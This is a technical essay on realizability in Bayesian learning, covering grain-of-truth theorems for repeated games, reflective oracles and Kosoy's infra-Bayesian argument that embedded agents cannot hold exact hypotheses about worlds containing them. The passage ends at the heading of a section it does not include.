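# The infra-Bayesian objection to realizability in logical induction and grain-of-truth results

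## What it means for the truth to be among a learner's hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption, in the mathematical theory of learning, that the true environment is one of the hypotheses a learner starts with and has a prior probability above zero. Many of the strongest theorems about ideal learners depend on it. Game theorists say that a prior with this property has a "grain of truth", however little probability it puts on the truth.

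Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They proposed it largely because they think realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, fails where it matters most. An artificial agent runs on hardware that is part of the world, so the world is more complex than anything the agent can compute. If that is right, a theorem that assumes realizability does not apply to such an agent. The objection bears on two bodies of work from 2016: a solution to the grain-of-truth problem in game theory, and logical induction, a method for putting probabilities on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It affects one more than the other, and the difference depends on what realizability gives a learner and what the learner still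 has without it.

### What a prior guarantees

In the simplest case an environment is a source of symbols, such as coin flips or weather reports. Mathematically it is a rule that gives, for every finite string x, the probability that the sequence begins with x. A hypothesis is an object of the same kind, a candidate for the environment. A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), its prior probability, before any data come in. The learner then forecasts with the weighted average of them all, the Bayes mixture:

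ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

As data arrive, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave those data a high probability. Realizability means that the true environment μ is among the hypotheses and has prior weight w(μ) > 0. If w(μ) = 0, the prior is misspecified, and no evidence can correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by some factor, so a weight of zero stays zero.

The basic guarantee takes two lines to prove. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and in particular ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x). Now score the forecasts by log loss: when a symbol turns up to which the forecaster gave probability p, the forecaster pays −log₂ p bits. Certainty in the right symbol costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, so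 the payments on a string x add up to −log₂ ξ(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w(μ)

The left side is the learner's total log loss. The term −log₂ μ(x) is the log loss of someone who knew the truth from the start. The learner therefore loses at most −log₂ w(μ) bits more than that person over the whole sequence, however long it is. If the learner gave the truth a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the difference is at most 20 bits.

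A bounded total also means that the forecasts must improve. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that the squared gaps between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities, suitably measured, have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w(μ)), so the gaps shrink to zero. Decisions based on the mixture then eventually do about as well as decisions based on the truth, for any bounded loss function. Hutter favours the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, whose list includes every computable probability distribution, with more weight on those that a short program can generate. Although the length of this list makes realizability look like a mild assumption, the resulting mixture is not computable, so the forecaster has to be a more powerful machine than any of the worlds it is sure to learn.

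The derivation never used the fact that μ is true, so the inequality holds for every hypothesis on the list, whatever the world is doing. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this in terms of experts, with a Bayesian learner never falling more than −log w(ν) behind any expert ν. Realizability adds the assumption that one of the experts is right. Without it, the learner still stays within this bound of the best expert on the list, but that expert may predict badly. Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner's beliefs can then oscillate forever, its stated probabilities need not match frequencies, and its estimates of something as simple as an average can be arbitrarily bad. They also point out that the bound covers only prediction, a limitation that matters more for agents than for forecasters. The optimality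 results they know of for the *actions* of Solomonoff-style agents all assume realizability.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger kind of convergence in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states and proves the theorem. Let P be the learner's probability distribution over infinite sequences and Q the true one, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability one, the two distributions merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the entire future, conditional on the past, goes to zero. A prior with a grain of truth meets the condition because P(A) is at least w(μ)Q(A) for every event A.

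The theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon simulated two forecasters with sharply opposed priors about a coin, using data generated so that the theorem applies. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average disagreement about the future was still 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000.

An agent faces a more serious limit, because the forecasts merge given the past that actually happened, and that past depends on what the agent did. Someone who drives the coast road every day learns to predict the coast road, but their beliefs about the mountain road can stay as wrong as they were on the first day, even if the truth is in their prior and every condition of the theorem holds. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, rely on this kind of on-path convergence and state that their learning agents typically do not learn to predict what would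 follow from policies they never try. Realizability alone therefore does not make an agent act well.

### Laplace's rule on three sequences

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the effects of misspecification can vary. After h heads in N flips, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (h+1)/(N+2) of landing heads. A Bayesian makes this forecast when they assume that the flips are independent tosses of one coin and start with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. After 1,826,213 mornings without a failure, it gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow.

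Suppose first that the coin really does land heads 70% of the time. By the law of large numbers, h/N tends to 0.7, and so does the forecast. But a uniform prior over a continuum gives each exact bias a probability of zero, so on the strict definition the truth has no weight, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover the case. As QuantEcon notes, the forecast for the next flip converges to the truth, but the forecast for the infinite future never does, because the learner always gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.7. The loss bound is also slightly weaker. Hutter's version for continuous families lets the excess loss grow with the logarithm of the number of flips, while the countable version bounds it by a constant. It still seems fair to call this prior well specified, since it gives positive probability to every interval around the true bias.

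Now suppose the flips alternate strictly, starting with heads. The rule gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 after an even number of flips and slightly more after an odd number, so its forecast converges to 1/2. A coin of any bias is extremely unlikely to produce this sequence, so the prior is misspecified. The best approximation in the prior is a fair coin, which predicts the sequence poorly. The rule loses about 103 bits on the first 100 flips, three more than a fair-coin forecaster and 103 more than a forecaster who knew the pattern. If the learner had moved a weight of 2⁻²⁰ from the coins to the hypothesis "strict alternation", the bound would cap its total loss at 20 bits, however long the sequence. The plain rule passes 20 bits on the nineteenth flip.

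The remaining sequence comes in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each block the rule gives these forecasts:

| Block just finished | Flips so far | Flips with that outcome | Forecast of the same outcome next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 2/3 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 |
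| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 2/3 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.662 |

The 2/3 comes from the doubling block lengths. If the latest block has length L, the flips that match it number L + L/4 + L/16 and so on, or about 4L/3, out of a total of L + L/2 + L/4 and so on, or about 2L. The rule therefore gives probability 2/3 to an outcome that will not occur during the next 2L flips. After the block of 16 heads, it takes 11 of the following 32 tails to bring the forecast back to even odds, and each later block likewise takes about a third of its length. The forecast never settles, and there is no best coin for it to settle on, because the share of heads keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3.

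A learner with fewer hypotheses fares worse. Suppose it considers only two coins, one with heads at 2/3 and one with heads at 1/3, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin and each tail halves them. After 31 flips the learner favours the heads-heavy coin by 2,048 to 1. After the next 32 flips, all tails, the odds are about two million to one the other way, and the swings keep growing. This is the endless oscillation that Demski and Garrabrant warn of, and the learner is always most confident just before the data turn. The relative loss bound holds throughout, so the learner's total loss never exceeds that of the better coin by more than one bit, but neither coin predicts the data well.

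### Agents inside their worlds

In all these examples the learner watches the sequence from outside. The standard theory of ideal agents lets the learner act but still places it outside its environment. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, call this the Cartesian framework, in which the universe divides cleanly into agent and environment, and the two affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. The best-known example is Hutter's AIXI, which forecasts with Solomonoff's prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the framework with Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the pixels on the screen. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Realizability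 is therefore easy for him to satisfy. AIXI is in a similar position, since it is uncomputable while the environments it considers are computable.

An embedded agent is part of the environment that it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with Emmy, who has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world and made of the same material, and things in that world, including Emmy herself, can change how she thinks. A complete model of her surroundings would have to include a complete model of Emmy. The claim that no agent can hold such a model is called irreflexivity, and much of the objection depends on it. Appel and Kosoy argue from computational cost: if the environment is more complex than the learning algorithm, then no hypothesis the algorithm can easily compute describes that environment perfectly. They conclude that the realizable setting is "usually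 only a toy model". Outside that setting, there are classical results for ordinary prediction problems in which the learner approaches the best approximation among its hypotheses, as Laplace's rule did with the alternating flips. Appel and Kosoy object that there are few such results for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what happens to it. Even for a Bayesian that only observes, the best result they found requires extra assumptions about the long-run regularity of the true environment.

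Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent as an ordinary physical part. It would remain a problem even if the agent's hypotheses included the correct physics. The laws of physics don't single out an observer, so a full account of the particles in a room doesn't settle which of them make up the agent's camera or what the camera shows. A Cartesian agent needs further assumptions, usually called bridge rules, to get from physical states to its observations and from its actions to physical effects.

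The dispute is about how much of this the work of 2016 settled. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, to build a class of environments large enough to contain the agents that reason about it. *Logical Induction*, published the same year by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable way to price mathematical sentences so that no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profit from the prices at bounded risk. Demski and Garrabrant treat neither result as final. They credit reflective oracles with a very general solution to the grain-of-truth problem but object that the agents need unlimited processing power, and they describe logical induction as an early attempt. One can still hold that the paradoxes of self-reference were the fundamental obstacle, that these papers removed it, and that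 only approximation remains. Kosoy replies, in the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, that an agent which counts itself as part of the universe is in the nonrealizable setting by definition, because it cannot have a full description of something larger than itself. On that view, a theorem that assumes a grain of truth is about a case that no embedded agent is ever in. This objection cannot apply unchanged to logical induction, since Appel and Kosoy themselves place logical inductors in the nonrealizable setting.

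## What the grain-of-truth theorems prove and what they assume

The grain-of-truth problem comes from the theory of repeated games, where most of a player's environment consists of other players who are also learning. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees every move, but does not know the others' strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each next move after every possible history of moves. Each player starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the opponents' strategies, and updates it by Bayes' rule. They play a best response to their belief, meaning a strategy with the highest expected payoff when later rounds count for less than earlier ones. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's belief gives positive probability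 to the strategies the opponents actually use, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest.

The prediction half of this theorem is Blackwell and Dubins's result on merging, applied to sequences of moves. Its condition is harder to meet here than it was for coins, because the true strategies are best responses to the players' beliefs. Suppose each player believes that the other uses some strategy from a class P, and chooses a best response to that belief. Unless those best responses are also in P, each player has ruled out what the other is doing. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) examined the condition, which amounts to the players agreeing beforehand on which events are possible, and came to doubt that the theorem was relevant to learning.

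The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class. A class that contains only a single Nash equilibrium meets the best-response condition, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies also meets it, but no belief lets a player learn to predict every member, because for any forecasting rule, some opposing strategy always makes the move to which the rule assigns the lower probability.

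Small examples in between exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always scores higher by defecting than by cooperating, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One example is the class of strategies that cooperate until round t (which may be infinite) or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. After any defection, the opponent will keep defecting, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. This amounts to cooperating until a certain round and then defecting, which is already a strategy in the class, so the class contains its own best responses. Leike and colleagues point out that this is no longer true if one adds tit-for-tat, the strategy that copies the opponent's last move.

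### Why the computable strategies fail

The obvious large class, the computable strategies, fails even though a prior can give each one positive weight. These are the strategies that a program with access to coin flips can carry out, and there are only countably many programs. The game of matching pennies shows why the class fails. Two players each show heads or tails, and the matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses one if they differ. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

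Suppose the matcher's prior covers all computable strategies, and some deterministic program s is a best response to it. Then another program can run s on the history so far and show the opposite side. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) calls such a strategy an "evil twin". The twin is computable, so the prior gives it some weight, say 2⁻²⁰.

Suppose the mismatcher plays the twin and the matcher cares only about the current round. If s is a best response, the matcher shows a side only when they think the opponent is at least as likely to show that side as the other. Since the twin always does the opposite of s, the matcher's forecast never gives the twin's actual move a probability above 1/2, and each round adds at least one bit to the matcher's log loss. But the mixture bound caps the total loss at 20 bits, so by round 21 at the latest the matcher must expect the twin's move and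 want to depart from s, which means s was not a best response. A patient matcher would also want to depart from s, because once the forecasts have merged with the truth, they expect to lose nearly a point in every round by sticking with s and could average zero by flipping a coin.

Allowing randomized programs still doesn't put a best response in the class. If a randomized strategy is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomized one plays with positive probability. A program can play such a strategy by estimating the probabilities of the two moves until it establishes that one exceeds 1/3, then making that move. A computable randomized best response would therefore give a computable deterministic one, which the deterministic case rules out. Best responses to the prior exist, but none is computable, so two players who best-respond to this prior each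 give zero weight to the other's actual strategy. Leike and colleagues remark that this is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

### The impossibility theorems

The problem is not specific to computability. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players who optimize against suitably diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. The theorem concerns a set of strategies that the players regard as conventional. In many games, including matching pennies, no set that is neutral between the players and their moves can meet both of these conditions: each player can learn to predict every strategy in the set, and each has a best response in the set. Neutrality requires, for example, that a set containing a strategy also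 contain the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. It also requires that a set containing a randomized strategy contain some deterministic strategy that the randomized one could be mistaken for.

Any ordinary limit on complexity gives a neutral set. In a draft under the same title, Nachbar (1996) mentions strategies without memory, strategies that remember a fixed number of rounds, and strategies that a finite program can carry out. A player can have beliefs that allow accurate prediction throughout such a set, but needs a strategy that breaks the limit to profit from the predictions. For example, if both players treat each other as coins of unknown bias and forecast by Laplace's rule, each will play the best response to its forecast, so neither will behave like a coin. As Nachbar observes, each in effect takes the other to be the less sophisticated player. The 2003 paper also extends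 the result to players who randomize and optimize only approximately, which the earlier paper had left mostly open as a way around it.

Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, make no assumption about the players' priors at all. They start from matching pennies and add a small random amount to every payoff. The amounts come from a continuous distribution, in a single draw before play begins, and each player learns only their own. A strictly rational player will randomize only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. In their example the players win snacks instead of money. If the history of play leads player B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127, B will randomize only if B's utilities u satisfy

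0.127 u(buy a cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink a coke) + 0.873 u(buy a shake)

There are finitely many histories of any given length, so B faces only countably many such equations, and utilities drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy one of them with probability zero. Both players therefore always make a definite move. If both also forecast well, each is nearly sure of the other's move, and one of them would prefer a different move, so at least one player forecasts badly in every round.

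That argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Patient players might settle into deterministic conditional patterns that the other side can predict, at least some of the time. Foster and Young address this by showing that good forecasts would force both players to randomize through arbitrarily long stretches of play, which is possible only for a set of payoffs with probability zero. Their theorem covers small perturbations of every finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give each move a positive probability. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium and that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of their forecasts does not go to zero.

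### Reflective oracles

The problem in matching pennies came from a program that predicts another and does the opposite. Reflective oracles, introduced in 2015, allow programs to predict each other in this way without contradiction.

Let T be a program that can flip coins and can consult an oracle O. Write λ(1 | x) for the probability that T outputs 1 when its input is x, and λ(0 | x) for the probability that it outputs 0. The two may add up to less than 1, because T may run forever. A query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a rational number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle replies 1 for yes or 0 for no, possibly at random, and O(T, x, p) stands for the probability that it replies 1. In the binary version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle is reflective if, for every query,

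λ(1 | x) > p implies O(T, x, p) = 1, and

λ(0 | x) > 1 − p implies O(T, x, p) = 0.

The probabilities on the left are those of T running with this same oracle, so the definition is circular and amounts to a consistency requirement. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. Between those values it may give either answer or randomize. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2024) revises the earlier treatment and narrows this freedom. There must now be a single point q in that range below which the oracle answers yes and above which it answers no, and it may randomize only at q. In effect, q divides the 0.2 probability of never stopping between the two outputs.

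Suppose a program D asks the oracle whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code.) Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, D would output 1 with probability above 1/2, and the definition would require the oracle to answer yes with certainty, so r would be 1. If r were above 1/2, D would output 0 with probability above 1/2, and r would have to be 0. So r must be 1/2, which the definition allows because D then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query yes with probability 1/2, which avoids the contradiction that either definite answer would cause. If D asks about 0.7 instead, the same steps give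 r = 0.3, and D outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

The first existence proof used a fixed-point argument that gave no way to find such an oracle. Leike and colleagues later showed that a limit-computable one exists. A function f is limit-computable if there is a program φ whose output φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as the number of steps k grows. You can stop at any step and use the current value, but in general you can't tell how close it is to f(x). The halting problem is limit-computable, for example. If you guess that a program runs forever until you see it stop, your guess is eventually right for every program, but while a program is still running you don't know whether the guess is right yet.

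To build the oracle, Leike and colleagues number all the queries. At stage k they give provisional replies to the first k queries, as multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and check them for consistency by running the programs for k steps. They then look for a consistent refinement at stage k + 1 and backtrack if there is none. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search revises each stage only finitely often, and the replies converge to a reflective oracle. They also prove that programs cannot use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could compute the limit-computable oracle's reply about itself and do the opposite without randomness, which brings back the contradiction.

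### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues fix a reflective oracle O and let P be the class of all strategies that programs with access to O can carry out. P includes all computable strategies, which are hard to list on their own because no algorithm can tell in general which programs always produce a move. P is easy to list because a player can use O to locate the crossover point q for any program, whether or not it halts, by repeatedly halving an interval. The player then uses q as the probability of the move. Every program therefore defines a proper strategy, so listing all programs lists all of P.

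P also contains best responses. Suppose a player must choose between moves α and β, and let V(α) and V(β) be the highest expected payoffs available after each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A program with the oracle can estimate both values as precisely as anyone likes, but if they happen to be equal, no finite amount of precision will confirm it, and a program that waits for a verdict may wait forever. The construction sidesteps the comparison. It defines a program that outputs α with probability

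½ [V(α) − V(β) + 1]

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If α is better, by however small a margin, the reply is yes and the player makes move α. If β is better, the reply is no. In a tie the reply may be random, but then both moves are equally good. The result is an optimal strategy in P, and a randomized one wherever the oracle breaks ties at random.

So players who know the game and each other's strategies can find a Nash equilibrium inside P. Each player's program computes a best response to the other programs, which refer back to it, and the oracle resolves the circular references.

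For players who have to learn, the class must also contain the beliefs. A belief about an opponent is a weighted average of strategies, which is itself a strategy, and Wyeth and colleagues show that P contains one, called ζ, that dominates the whole class. For every strategy π in P there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. If the weights w(π) add up to 1, the ordinary Bayes mixture will do. Solomonoff-style weights add up to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below, which makes the division in Bayes' rule a problem. The paper's solution is a program Q that refers to its own completed version. After a history in which the opponent's moves so far are h, Q makes the next move a with probability

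Σ w(π) · [π(h) / ζ(h)] · π(a | h)

where ζ is what the oracle makes of Q, and π(h) and ζ(h) are the probabilities of the moves so far. Multiplying by ζ(h) to get the probability of the longer sequence cancels the denominator and leaves Σ w(π) π(ha), which is at least w(π) π(ha) for each π. This is the mixture bound again, but unlike Solomonoff's mixture, ζ belongs to the class it averages over.

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two versions of the property. A class of strategies P and a class of games have the ordinary grain of truth property if two conditions hold for every player, every game in the class and all opposing strategies in P. Every event that can really happen must have positive probability under the player's belief, and P must contain a best response to that belief. The strong property also requires the belief to be an explicit mixture of environments that gives positive weight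 to the true one, made up of the game and the opponents together. The strong version is realizability, and it brings the fixed limit on excess log loss, which the ordinary version does not guarantee.

### Known repeated games

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting the ordinary property is enough. Suppose the payoffs are computable, every player believes that each opponent plays ζ, and every player chooses a best response to that belief from P. Then ζ dominates these responses, so no player has ruled out what the others are doing, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. For every ε > 0 there is almost surely a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In matching pennies, players who discount the future heavily end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probabilities. A Bayesian never has a positive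 reason to randomize, but these players do so because the two moves become exactly equal in value and the oracle breaks the tie.

The impossibility theorems remain true, so the construction must violate a condition of each. For Nachbar's theorem, it violates the condition on deterministic strategies. One strategy in P queries the oracle in round t for what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. It disagrees with each deterministic program in at least one round, so no deterministic strategy in P matches it in every round. The step used against randomized computable strategies therefore does not apply here.

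Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that the class they use is countable, so one can't perturb the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can answer freely about programs that don't halt, which leaves enough room to make two moves exactly equal in value. This reply removes the contradiction, but the paper does not dwell on the fact that the convergence theorem covers almost none of the games in which Foster and Young prove that learning fails. Only countably many payoffs are computable, and a draw from a continuous distribution misses all of them with probability one. This limitation seems minor for software agents, whose payoffs someone has written in finite code, but it matters more if the payoffs are supposed to be human tastes, which was the case Foster and Young had in mind.

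The revision also corrects the original's treatment of the theorem for known repeated games. Leike and colleagues had said in 2016 that the theorem followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's result. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, that paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution". It concentrated on unknown games, never explicitly built the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions require, and said unnecessarily that all players must know the others to be Bayesian. Its oracles also covered only binary alphabets, so any other alphabet had to be encoded in bits. Wyeth (2025), in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, describes the revision as in effect a "journal version" that mostly spells out definitions and algorithms the original had left implicit. That seems fair, since the oracle and the overall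 proof strategy are the same. But of the two papers, only the later one proves that Bayesian players converge in known games.

### Unknown games

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough, even the strong kind. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing the game or that there is another player. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. The matcher could do much better by always showing heads, and so could the mismatcher by learning the matcher's simple pattern and showing the opposite side.

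Neither player changes its routine, because each prior gives the truth a positive weight but also gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from the current routine leads to zero reward forever. The routine earns some reward, so testing an alternative never looks worth the risk, and without a test neither player gets evidence against that world. Each player predicts the moves that occur perfectly well, but play never approaches an equilibrium.

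Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws an environment at random from the current posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Any environment with some posterior weight can be drawn, including those in which leaving the routine is harmless. The player has to stick with each draw long enough for a plan to work, and that length depends on the effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the total discounted weight remains. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the horizon is 7 steps for ε = 1/2 and 44 steps for ε = 1/100. The player lets ε shrink over time, and so sticks with later draws for longer.

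Earlier work had shown that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in a single-agent setting, meaning that the expected gap between the player's result and the best possible one, in the situations that actually arise, goes to zero. The oracle supplies the two other facts that the multi-player theorem needs. Each player's environment, which includes the other players, belongs to the class of environments the player considers, and Thompson sampling over that class is itself a strategy in P. So the players have a strong grain of truth about each other. Then, in any computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. The players need not know at the start that the others exist. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so some limit-computable strategies converge in this way.

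In the revision, Wyeth and colleagues tighten the condition on the weights, which must now sum to 1 and be ones a program can estimate to any chosen precision. The 2016 paper noted that Solomonoff-style weights don't sum to 1 and called this unimportant. That is true for the mixture, because the oracle fills the gap. But Thompson sampling draws an environment according to the weights, so if they sum to less than 1, the draw can fail and leave the player without a move.

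### The assumptions

The main theorems differ in what the players know and in how strong the conclusion is:

| Players | What they know at the start | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Best responders to the actual strategies | The game and all strategies | An exact Nash equilibrium exists in P, and holds even after histories that never occur |
| Bayesians who expect ζ from each opponent | A repeated game in which all moves are visible | Play almost surely comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium |
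| Thompson samplers | Only that the environment is in the class | The probability of an ε-best response tends to 1 |

The 2016 paper and its revision prove realizability for players and games inside the class. This is a real achievement, because the environments include other learners as capable as the one doing the learning. But both papers assume membership in the class, which requires the game to be computable, at least with the oracle, and every opponent to play a strategy from P. If an opponent does something that no program with access to O could do, the theorems don't establish whether anyone will learn to predict it.

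All players must also consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, because the definition leaves room for choice about programs that don't halt. For any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Two players with different oracles can therefore each fall outside the other's class. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and admit that it is hard to justify. They suggest that it makes more sense for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, since only one oracle is involved, and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture. The assumption is unnecessary if the environment contains no oracle users, because the player's class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can estimate, whichever oracle the player has. It matters in the grain-of-truth problem, where the other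 players reason in the same way.

Limit-computability doesn't remove this assumption, although both papers use it to argue that one can approximate their solution as closely as one likes. Players could agree on a search procedure that converges to a particular oracle and all run it. But at any finite time they would have only provisional replies of unknown accuracy, and the convergence theorems apply to players who have the finished oracle.

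The remaining assumption is that each player is a Cartesian agent, connected to its environment only by its actions and its percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the environment a player faces, as a mathematical object, does not depend on that player's own strategy. The environment may contain other players who use the same oracle, or a program that predicts what the player will do next. But nothing that happens in the game can damage the machine the player runs on, change the player's code or cut off its access to the oracle.

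## Whether an agent can hold an exact hypothesis about a world that contains it

An embedded agent has to form beliefs about a world that includes its own computations. Kosoy has argued in several places that no such agent can have an exactly correct hypothesis about that world. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world includes the agent.
2. An exact hypothesis about the world is therefore at least as costly to compute as the agent.
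3. An agent cannot evaluate a hypothesis that is as costly to compute as the agent itself.
4. So the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses.

In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that a learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation than the learner itself, and the learner therefore can't be part of any of them. In Kosoy's words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this belief a probability of one because all their hypotheses have low computational complexity.

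*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, calls the obstacle irreflexivity and lists four settings in which realizability fails. In one, the world is open and too complex for any agent to model exactly. In another, the agent has no Cartesian boundary, so outside forces might change its code. In the third, the agent modifies itself and so needs a model of itself. In the fourth, agents model each other. The essay illustrates this last setting with a predictor, Omega, that has a perfect model of a man called Bob. Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob.

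Only three of these settings depend on the agent being part of what it models. The open world would be too complex even for an agent that watched it from outside, so the conclusion could still hold there even if premise 1 were false.

### Size and cost

Premise 1 is hard to deny for a physical machine, but it does not always matter. A Cartesian hypothesis specifies which observations follow from which actions, and an agent can use one without a theory of its own behavior. A chess program needs a model of the board and perhaps of its opponent, but not of its own search. An agent has to appear in its own hypotheses only if the environment responds to something about the agent other than its actions, for example if its processor overheats, an update overwrites its code or another program reads that code.

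An agent can store an exact description of a world that contains it. Premise 2 is therefore false in the form people often give it, which says that a model of the world can't fit inside the agent because it must contain a model of the agent and of everything else. A whole can have a shorter description than one of its parts. For example, a few lines of code will print every string of a thousand bits, but most of those strings have no description much shorter than a thousand bits. The laws of physics and a simple initial state might likewise take less space to write down than an agent that eventually arises from them. A program can also contain a complete description of itself. A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and the same trick lets any program obtain its own code and reason about it.

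Appel and Kosoy avoid this objection by arguing from the amount of computation required. Someone who runs the whole world step by step also has to run the agent, however short the code for the world is. But an agent that deliberates for an hour and then always answers "yes" takes a lot of computation to run and is trivial to predict. So if an exact hypothesis only has to get the agent's behaviour right, premise 2 holds only for agents whose behaviour can't be predicted with much less computation than running them takes. This is plausible for a capable agent, whose thinking presumably affects what it does, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the agent being part of the world.

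### Two arguments against a perfect self-model

One of the two reasons Kosoy gives Filan for premise 3 is that if you hear a prediction of what you will do, you may do the opposite. This is the "evil twin" problem from matching pennies, with the agent as its own twin. It shows that no method of self-prediction works for every agent, but some agents can still predict themselves correctly. An agent that never defies its own predictions can do so trivially, by deciding what to do and then predicting that.

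The other reason is about cost. Suppose an agent spends T steps on each decision, and one of its hypotheses simulates the whole world, including those T steps and R further steps for everything else. To get a forecast from this hypothesis before it decides, the agent would need

T + R ≤ T

which is impossible for any finite T if R is above zero. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it raises T on both sides. The agent could run the simulation at a tenth of real speed, and after a hundred days compare the result with its records of the first ten. That might confirm the hypothesis, but the simulation would fall further behind every day and never produce a forecast.

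This argument is stronger than the diagonal one because it applies to agents that do what a hypothesis predicts as well as to agents that do the opposite. But it assumes that the agent can use a hypothesis only by simulating it.

### Learning without simulating

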